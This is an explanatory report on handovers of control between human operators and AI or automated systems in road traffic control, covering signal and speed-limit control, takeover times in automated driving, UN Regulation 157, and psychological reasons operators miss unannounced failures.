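# Handover between people and AI in road traffic control

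## How road traffic is controlled and what a handover is

Road traffic control uses signals, signs and speed limits to determine which vehicles may move, where and how fast. Traditionally, engineers wrote the rules in advance and machines carried them out. Some road authorities now use AI traffic controllers, machine-learning systems that set signals, speed limits or lane closures on public roads. People remain responsible for these systems, and control sometimes passes between a person and the machine. A transfer in either direction is called a handover, and a transfer to the person is also called a takeover.

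Takeovers are hazardous because the person has often stopped following the situation closely and tends to have to take over when something is already going wrong. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in cars, aircraft and industrial plants, so much of the evidence relevant to road traffic control comes from those settings.

### One control cycle at a junction

A typical four-way junction has eight vehicle movements and four pedestrian ones, as the engineer Grady Hillhouse (2019) explains in *How Do Traffic Signals Work?* Engineers group these movements into phases so that movements in the same phase do not conflict. For example, left turns from opposite directions can share a phase on an American road because neither crosses the other's path.

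Suppose a car stops at a red light on a side street, over an inductive loop, a coil in the road surface that works like a large metal detector. The loop is connected to the signal controller in a roadside cabinet, which registers a "call", meaning that somebody is waiting. The controller ends the main road's green and shows amber for roughly one second per 10 mph of speed limit. It then holds every approach at red for about a second to let the junction clear, and gives the side street a green.

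Three settings determine how long that green lasts, according to the *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a US Federal Highway Administration handbook since replaced by a second edition. The signal stays green for at least the minimum green, typically 10 to 15 seconds on a fast main road and 2 to 5 for a left turn. After that, each vehicle that crosses the detector extends the green, until a gap longer than the "passage time" ends it. If cars keep coming while others wait, the maximum green ends it. The maximum also limits the effect of a broken detector, which could otherwise hold the green for an empty street by registering a car that isn't there. Such a fault is a silent failure if the controller neither detects nor announces it.

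A traffic management centre is a control room where operators watch and direct many junctions at once. One signal system, SCATS, covers more than 65,000 junctions in 33 countries, according to its owner, the New South Wales Government. In SCATS, software in each cabinet collects detector readings and controls the lights, and a regional computer coordinates up to 250 junctions. Every cycle, the regional computer adjusts the cycle length (the time to run through all the phases), the split (each phase's share of that time) and the offset (the lag between one junction's cycle and the next junction's, which lets a group of cars get several green lights in a row). A central computer can link 64 such regions.

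Operators get live displays and fault reports, and they can intervene by hand. But one operator can monitor at most ten junctions at a time, so watching every junction in a full region would take 25 people. Operators are therefore likely to look at a junction only after an alarm or a complaint.

### Variable speed limits on a motorway

Variable speed limits follow a similar cycle, usually to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system near Nashville, Tennessee. Roadside radars report average speeds every 30 seconds, and software picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph, in steps of 10, for each overhead gantry. Safety guards then check the choice. These are fixed rules that change a controller's output if it breaks a constraint, for example by capping the speed limit at the legal maximum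 for that stretch. The traffic management centre's software checks the limits again and posts them, and the cycle repeats.

No step in this cycle requires a person to act. The operator monitors the road, records incidents and can set a special maximum limit, for instance during roadworks.

### Fixed-time, adaptive and learned control

In fixed-time control, engineers calculate green times from past traffic counts and set different plans for different hours and days. The signals do not respond to the traffic actually present. Actuated control is the side-street case above, in which simple rules extend or shorten a green when detectors register vehicles. Adaptive control continually recalculates the timings from measured or predicted traffic. SCATS does this every cycle, while FHWA's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology* describes adaptive systems in general as doing it every few minutes. Learned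 control uses a decision rule that software has acquired from data or practice. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

Specialists disagree about which of these types of control is most common. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, say it is actuated control, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Chat2SPaT*, say it is fixed-time control. They may differ because the first team works in the United States and most of the second works in China.

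The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built shows what "learned" means in practice. It receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the time that the current greens have lasted. It then chooses which of eight compatible pairs of phases to serve next, and a fixed rule blocks any choice that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance period. Its reward at each step is

r = −Σ (d / 300)

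where d is the delay in seconds of each vehicle at the junction, 300 seconds is the longest delay that the designers expected, and the sum runs over all the vehicles. Ten cars that have each lost 30 seconds give a reward of −1, and an empty junction gives 0. Training pushes the controller towards choices that keep the total near zero. The formula contains no term for pedestrians or ambulances, so the controller has no reason to favour them unless somebody adds a rule.

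In simulation, this controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with optimised actuated control. A version trained on a single pattern of journeys got worse when the pattern changed substantially, but one trained on varied patterns still beat actuated control even on very unfamiliar ones. The tests used one imaginary junction and simulated drivers that nobody had calibrated against real ones, so the percentages may not hold on a real street. For handovers, the weakness on unfamiliar traffic matters more than the percentages, because operators are also likely to be busy when traffic is unusual.

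### The ladder of authority

Automated systems differ in how much they may do before a person gets involved. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, gives a ten-step scale that it credits to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the US National Research Council. Six steps are enough for road traffic, and the table shows them for a crash that blocks one lane of a motorway.

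| Step | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Informs | Displays the falling speeds; the operator works out the response |
| Recommends | Proposes a lane closure and a 40 mph limit, which the operator may adopt, change or ignore |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the closure and applies it once the operator accepts |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the closure and applies it after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels |
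| Acts and reports | Closes the lane, then notifies the operator |
| Acts alone | Closes the lane; the operator finds out only by looking |

Real systems occupy several of these steps. FHWA notes that in early schemes for managing a motorway together with its neighbouring roads, people wrote the response plans from their own experience, and each road operator could choose whether to use them. San Diego's software is one step higher. It processes traffic data and recommends response plans, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego*. Wang and colleagues built a tool that also makes recommendations. An engineer describes a signal plan in ordinary language, a language model helps turn the description into exact timings, and the engineer edits the result. The tool was right in over 94 per cent of some 300 tests, so the engineer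 still has to catch errors in up to 6 per cent of plans.

The Nashville speed limits belong near the top of the ladder. An ordinary actuated signal belongs at the very top because it changes all day without notifying anyone, so full autonomy is not new on the roads. It works for an actuated signal because the signal's rules are simple and its maximum green time limits the effect of most mistakes.

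The step from approval to veto matters a great deal because, if the operator is distracted, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows a veto goes ahead. Under FAA guidance, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are high. This advice is hard to apply to traffic control because one system may control both signals, where a single badly timed green does little harm, and lanes, where a wrong opening can kill someone.

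### Four kinds of handover

Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, divide handovers in automated cars into scheduled, imminent and driver-initiated ones. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* also separates scheduled from emergency handovers, and system-initiated from driver-initiated ones. In a traffic management centre, it helps to treat breakdowns as a fourth kind.

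A planned handover happens at a known time. An operator might take charge of the signals around a stadium ten minutes before a match ends and return them to automatic control once the crowd has gone. The operator has time to look at the cameras and read the plan before taking over.

In a handover requested by the system, the software detects a condition it cannot handle, such as missing radar data, and issues a takeover request, which is a warning that a person must take control. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment when harm follows if nobody acts.

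A breakdown, such as a server crash or a cable failure, interrupts control and forces a handover that nobody requested. Junctions may switch automatically to a fallback, the simpler mode used when the main controller stops, but the operator has to deal with the queues that have already formed.

The fourth kind of handover starts when a person distrusts the system. For example, an operator sees a long green light on an empty road and switches the junction to a fixed plan. The operator may have caught a real fault, or may have overridden a timing that makes sense only because of a junction half a mile away.

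A takeover also has two finishing points. Wintersberger and colleagues call control "sufficient" when a driver is physically able to steer and brake, and "full" only when the driver has regained situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Many studies stop timing at the first physical reaction. In a control room the gap between the two points could be long, since an operator can click "manual" in a second and still not know where the queues are.

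### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why takeovers go badly comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

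Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who now only watches may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this, and needs more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally.

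Operators also have trouble monitoring an automated system, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If managers installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more information, a person who has to check its decisions as they happen has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The Nashville system has 67 gantries and updates each one every 30 seconds, which makes 134 speed limits a minute. An operator can at most judge whether these limits look acceptable overall.

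Even the general picture can be misleading, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a lane is blocked, for example, adaptive signals might keep lengthening the green until even the longest green permitted cannot clear the queue.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice on the job, so those who work with a mediocre signal system may stay more skilled than those who work with an excellent one.

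Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it concerns process plants, which differ from road networks. Few traffic operators have ever run a whole city's signals by hand, so they have less manual skill to lose than plant operators. But operators who never had the skill are no better prepared to take over than those who have lost it.

Official guidance has adopted much of the argument. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), applies it to road systems and warns about operators who are out of the loop, meaning they no longer follow a process closely enough to control it. Such operators may receive an alarm and not know what to do about it. The FAA standard adds that users must be able to resume manual control without relying on skills that automation may have weakened.

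### Three ways of being unsupervised

An AI traffic controller is unsupervised if no person can notice and correct its errors in time, even if an organisation chart names someone as responsible for it.

In the simplest case, nobody has the job. A small town may have signals but no control room, or a control room that closes at night. The SCATS brochure advertises that junctions, once configured, can run without further manual intervention.

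In other cases, somebody has the job but cannot notice an error in time. The operator is awake and at the desk, but the fault is rare, no alarm sounds, and the wrong output looks much like the right one. What Bainbridge wrote about monitoring applies to this operator. Better displays and alarms can help, but only if the designers foresaw the fault.

Even an operator who knows what to do in principle may, as PIARC points out, get the alert too late to do it. Suppose a gantry near Nashville wrongly shows 70 mph and traffic has stopped half a mile beyond it. A car passing under the sign at that speed reaches the queue in about 26 seconds. An operator who spots the mistake at once can correct the sign for later drivers, but not for a driver who has already passed it. Extra staff would not help that driver, although they would help the town with the empty control room. For failures that unfold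 within seconds, Bainbridge accepted only a reliable automatic response. Where engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all.

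## How drivers take back control after a warning

Most of what researchers know about takeover requests comes from experiments on drivers of automated cars. SAE International, a standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film, and the car must issue a takeover request when it reaches its limits. A Level 3 driver is in much the same position as an operator who does other work while an AI traffic controller runs the signals.

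### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The lane markings run out ahead, so the car sounds a chime and displays a takeover request. The driver notices the chime, looks up, puts the phone down, and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Meanwhile, the driver scans the road and perhaps the mirrors to work out what is wrong. The driver then decides whether to brake, steer or stay in the lane, and acts. After that, the driver still has to steady the car.

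Researchers time different parts of this sequence. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and counted how many used each measure. The table gives some of their counts and relates them to the example of the driver with the phone.

| What the driver does | Usual measure | Papers using it | Does takeover time cover it? |
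|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away from the phone | Gaze reaction time | 3 | Yes |
| Looks at the road | Road fixation time | 6 | Yes |
| Puts hands on the wheel or a foot on the pedal | Hands-on time | 14 | Yes |
| Checks the side mirror | Side-mirror time | 3 | Only if it happens before the first action |
| Brakes or steers deliberately | Takeover time | 25 | This is where the clock stops |
| Finishes changing lane | Lane-changing time | 3 | No |
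| Holds a steady course | Variation in lane position | 19 | No |

Takeover time covers the period up to the driver's first deliberate action, but not the time spent carrying out the manoeuvre and stabilising the car. A driver who jerks the wheel in fright after one second therefore scores better on this measure than one who checks the mirror and steers after three.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as the driver's first deliberate action. The most common rule is to stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its travel. But Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees, and braking thresholds as low as 0.036 per cent. Another 30 papers timed how long the driver took to switch the automation off, which may involve no steering or braking. Different laboratories could therefore record noticeably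 different times for the same takeover.

### What 129 experiments measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest statistical summary of takeover times. It covers 520 experimental conditions from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover times for these conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation describes how much the conditions differed, and individual drivers varied further within each condition.

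Drivers' average times to take back control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

To find out what makes takeovers faster or slower, the team analysed the data in three ways:

- They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. Because the researchers changed one thing and held the rest constant, these comparisons can show cause and effect. However, each one relied on only 4 to 17 experiments.
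- They correlated 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age and the type of alert, with takeover times across all the conditions. This used far more data, but experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too.
- They fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages that estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant and allowing for differences between experiments.

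The table shows the main results from the paired comparisons and the model. The model's figures start from a baseline of 2.15 seconds, its estimate for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible alert and no other traffic, by a driver looking at a screen without holding it.

| Change | Paired comparisons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
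| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Having to allow for other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Sound in the alert | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration in the alert | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | not included |

The two columns make different comparisons. The paired comparisons for sound and vibration, for example, are against visual-only alerts, and each comes from five or fewer experiments. The model's smaller estimates are probably a better guide to the effect of adding a chime or a vibrating seat.

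In the model, each feature multiplies the takeover time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Low urgency multiplies it by about 1.59, a handheld device by 1.26 and other traffic by 1.20. For a driver with all three, the model gives

T = 2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 seconds

which is nearly twice the overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time, which Zhang and colleagues explain by distinguishing between how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. The distinction may also explain why age had no consistent effect, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests. A cautious older driver may take over promptly when a younger one would wait.

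Part of the urgency effect may come from how researchers measure it, though. If an obstacle is five seconds away, nobody can record a takeover time of eight seconds. The averages also excluded drivers who never reacted, so experiments with short time budgets would report short times even if urgency had no effect on drivers.

Handheld devices delay takeover because moving the arms from the device to the wheel can take longer than noticing and interpreting the request. Purely auditory or mental tasks, such as listening to the radio or memorising numbers, had no clear effect on takeover time. But a driver who is deep in thought may put both hands on the wheel promptly and still misjudge the traffic.

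Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Because 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, many of the published times describe drivers who had recently practiced. On a real road, a driver might go months without a takeover request, so the slower first attempt is more relevant.

### Why the slowest drivers matter

If a car gives its driver seven seconds to take back control, the danger comes from the few drivers who take eight or more. The mean time by itself reveals little about them. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note of their own meta-analysis that individual times may be much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from the outliers.

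The meta-analysis offers some indirect information about slow drivers. In the 397 conditions with both figures available, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rose together, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to make takeover times more varied, and the number of very slow takeovers can grow much faster than the mean.

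An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose takeover times have a mean m of 3 seconds and a standard deviation s of 1.5 seconds, and that they follow a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, while the times themselves bunch up at the short end and have a long tail of slow responses. The bell curve of logarithms has variance

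σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223

and mean

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

so σ is about 0.472. A time of 10 seconds has a logarithm of 2.303, which lies (2.303 − 0.987)/0.472 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. About 0.27 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, or some 2,700 takeovers in every million. The same calculation for 7 seconds gives about 2 per cent.

Now suppose that something, perhaps a handheld phone, raises the mean to 4 seconds.

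| Invented case | Mean | Standard deviation | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 s | 1.5 s | 2.1% | 0.27% |
| Slower, same spread | 4 s | 1.5 s | 4.2% | 0.34% |
| Slower, spread grows in proportion | 4 s | 2 s | 7.8% | 1.5% |

If the average takeover takes one second longer but the spread stays the same, takeovers of more than 10 seconds become slightly more common. If the spread also grows in proportion, they become more than five times as common.

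The result also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. With an ordinary bell curve, a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds would put fewer than two takeovers per million above 10 seconds, instead of 2,700. A lognormal curve fit the 520 averages better than a bell curve, but averages needn't have the same distribution as individual drivers' times. Individual times usually have a long tail of slow responses, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), but the length of that tail is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget, partly because accidents may involve extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

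### How much warning drivers need

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a time budget should be. They report that drivers with longer budgets generally take over more slowly but more safely and smoothly, while drivers with very little time tend to overreact. The 2019 meta-analysis supports only the finding about speed, because it did not measure the quality of takeovers. In other experiments, drivers with more time controlled the car more steadily and had fewer accidents.

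Five of the experiments in the review illustrate the pattern:

| Speed | Time budgets tested | Mean takeover times | Suggested budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | at least 7 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | at least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

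Drivers generally take longer to take back control when they have more time to do so, but only by a fraction of the extra time. In the last experiment, drivers who had 12 more seconds took only one second longer to act.

Liang and colleagues argue that giving drivers more warning time makes the overall outcome worse past a certain point, so a graph of outcome against time budget would look like an upside-down U. This is a qualitative proposal, and nobody has yet measured the curve. Drivers who have too little time crash or swerve. When they have too much, safety levels off at a high level, but the takeover becomes inefficient and irritating. The main safety risk of a very early warning is that drivers see no reason for it, treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

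The review's own suggestion is to stop using one fixed budget for everybody. A car would predict how long its driver needs to take over, using cameras and sensors in the cabin together with information about the traffic, and then add a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The reviewers estimated the buffer by subtracting takeover times from suggested budgets in ten experiments. The average buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

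This figure is rough. Of the eight experiments that compared different budgets, six recommended the longest one they had tested, so a longer one might have done even better. The experiment with the 15-second budget also raises the average, and without it the buffer would be about 5.3 seconds. Preferences also vary a lot. In one study, older people preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one. An adaptive system would also have to predict the slow drivers correctly, and researchers know least about them.

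Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies. According to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, they found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration or braking, sharper sideways movement, more variation in lane position and moderately higher crash rates. A short takeover time is therefore poor evidence of a safe takeover, though this doesn't mean that acting quickly causes crashes, because drivers act quickest in situations that are already dangerous.

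The two meta-analyses disagree about the effects of urgency and traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with longer takeover times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, while the 2019 analysis found the reverse in both cases. The two analyses may use different definitions of urgency, since an alert can sound urgent when no collision is imminent. The effect of traffic remains unsettled, and both results are plausible because a busy road gives drivers more to check but may also keep them more alert.

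### Recovering steering and awareness

Even a driver who acts in good time needs several more seconds to avoid a collision. One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds between the driver's first action and the point where the automation reached its limit. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept the collision rate below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

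In the invented example above, drivers have 10 seconds, so a driver who needs 4 seconds after the first action has to begin within 6. About 44,000 in every million of these imaginary drivers would begin later than that, compared with the 2,700 who do nothing within 10 seconds.

After taking back control, drivers need much longer to steer steadily than to be able to avoid an obstacle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, had drivers resume control in a simulator, either at regular intervals or when they had looked away from the road for too long. In both cases, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. They steered better when the handovers came at regular, predictable intervals, but this advantage appeared only after about 10 seconds.

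Awareness of the surrounding traffic also returns in stages. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was going relative to their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

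A driver who takes over after three seconds may therefore have seen a car in the next lane without knowing how fast it is approaching. That could be enough to brake gently on an empty road, but not to change lanes in front of another car. Participants in this experiment only had to watch, so drivers who are also steering might need longer.

### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car, and almost all the others used a simulator. Simulators let researchers stage the same near-collision for every participant without hurting anyone, but takeover times measured in them could be longer or shorter than in a real car.

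Some features of simulator studies probably make drivers look slower than they would be on the road. Participants may feel less pressure to act because nobody can get hurt. Other features probably make drivers look faster. Participants know they are in an experiment, and most can guess that they will eventually have to take over. They also practise beforehand, rarely drive for hours before the request comes, and are usually awake and sober.

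Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. People who test automated cars for manufacturers are usually trained to watch the road and expect failures, and they are not reading on their phones, so their times are not evidence that ordinary drivers take over faster on real roads.

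Simulators are more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring exact times. If holding a tablet delays drivers in taking back control in a simulator, it probably does so on a motorway too, though the delay may not be 1.33 seconds. Almost all the studies involved cars, so they provide little evidence about how long drivers take to regain control of a loaded lorry.

### UN Regulation 157

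Regulators have had to choose a time budget despite these uncertainties. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars with an "Automated Lane Keeping System", a form of Level 3 automation for motorways and similar roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the amended version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and includes rules for automatic lane changes.

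The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car may issue one for a planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, or for an event unknown in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. When the car issues the demand, it must switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens. It can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, the kind of distraction that slowed drivers most in the meta-analysis.

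The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond to the takeover demand. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the start of the demand before beginning this manoeuvre, but can begin immediately if the car or its automation has a severe failure. The driver can override the system at any point.

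At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. In most experiments, a driver who did nothing in the time available would hit an obstacle, but under the regulation the car remains responsible for avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions throughout the transition. If the driver is asleep, the car is meant to stop rather than crash. In the invented example, it would stop for the 2,700 drivers per million who took longer than 10 seconds.

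A stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard, especially since the regulation lists the car's own lane as well as the hard shoulder as possible stopping places. The hazard grows if many cars stop or hand over at the same place. The rule also protects drivers less if they respond quickly but badly. Once they have taken control, the car no longer has to manage the situation, even though they may need another half minute to steer steadily.

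### Whether these cars are still on sale

In Europe, carmakers have largely withdrawn the Level 3 systems they used to sell. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option on the 7 Series. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that the system let drivers turn to other activities on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h, and that BMW had decided to drop it from the 2026 version of the car. Mercedes-Benz has shelved its Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, with the latest update of the S-Class, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026).

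BMW's stated reasons are commercial. Its head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW was still citing weak demand but continuing development. Mercedes also plans to return to Level 3, with a system that WardsAuto says will work at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the maximum the UN regulation allows.

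The withdrawals are therefore not evidence that takeovers went badly on real roads. They leave researchers with few ordinary Level 3 drivers to study for now, so simulators are likely to remain the main source of evidence. Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with an advanced Level 2 system that can drive from door to door but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. Its drivers can't count on a warning, because they are expected to notice the car's mistakes themselves.

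## Why people miss failures that come without a warning

When an AI traffic controller makes an error that no alarm covers, its operators are in the same position as Level 2 drivers. To catch such an error, a person has to look in the right place, recognise that something is wrong, realise that the system will not correct it, and act in time. Psychologists have found several reasons why people fail at this. All of them can look like carelessness, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

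### Attention fades during a watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied lapses of attention at the request of the Royal Air Force. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular single steps and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

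Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Watchers might become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or they might stop attending for a while. Signal detection theory helps to separate these possibilities. It assumes that every event gives the watcher an impression of some strength, and that the watcher reports a signal when the impression exceeds a personal threshold, c. Impressions of ordinary events and of real signals form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is the watcher's sensitivity, d′. If c is measured from the centre of the curve for ordinary events, then

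share of signals detected = Φ(d′ − c)

share of ordinary events wrongly reported = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies these formulas to invented numbers.

| Watcher | d′ | c | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Less sensitive | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| More reluctant to report | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
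| Not attending 18% of the time | 2.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 13% |

Detections fall by the same amount in all three cases, and only the false alarms differ. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague concluded that they become less sensitive. The 2025 review describes growing doubts that watchers lose sensitivity, partly because people in many of the experiments raised too few false alarms to show which explanation was right. A clearer display might help a watcher who has become less sensitive, but it would do little for one who is thinking about something else.

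### People miss rare targets more often

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in visual search experiments, in which people look for a particular object among many others. When the target appears in 10 per cent of images or fewer, untrained searchers may miss 40 per cent or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear well below 1 per cent of the time, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers, too, are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

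Researchers used to explain the effect mainly by the way people search. Searchers who rarely find a target often fail to look directly at it, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether mind wandering could explain the misses. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the groups. Because the researchers relied on people's own reports and could not assign anyone to daydream, the evidence that mind wandering causes misses is weaker than the evidence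 that rarity does.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the rare ones, and this also produced more false alarms. A traffic authority could try something similar by planting simulated faults in operators' displays, but it would have to make sure nobody mistook a real fault for an exercise.

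### Complacency towards reliable automation

In this research, complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught far fewer of these faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

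Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. People with several tasks take time away from the one that seems to need the least attention. This can be sensible, since checking a system that almost never fails usually finds nothing wrong. An operator who handles phone calls and incident reports while an AI traffic controller runs the signals is in the same situation that produced complacency in the experiment.

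### Acceptance of wrong advice

In the cases so far, the person doesn't notice the problem, but people may also follow the machine when they have the correct information in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They missed more events than participants without the computer, because they tended to overlook whatever it didn't mention. They also followed some wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and the fully accurate instruments.

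This problem matters most at the lower levels of AI authority, where the system recommends an action and a person approves it. An operator who approves a proposed lane closure without looking at the camera delays the closure without protecting against a mistake by the system.

### Loss of awareness out of the loop

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and then made the system fail. After discovering the failure, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Participants lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions.

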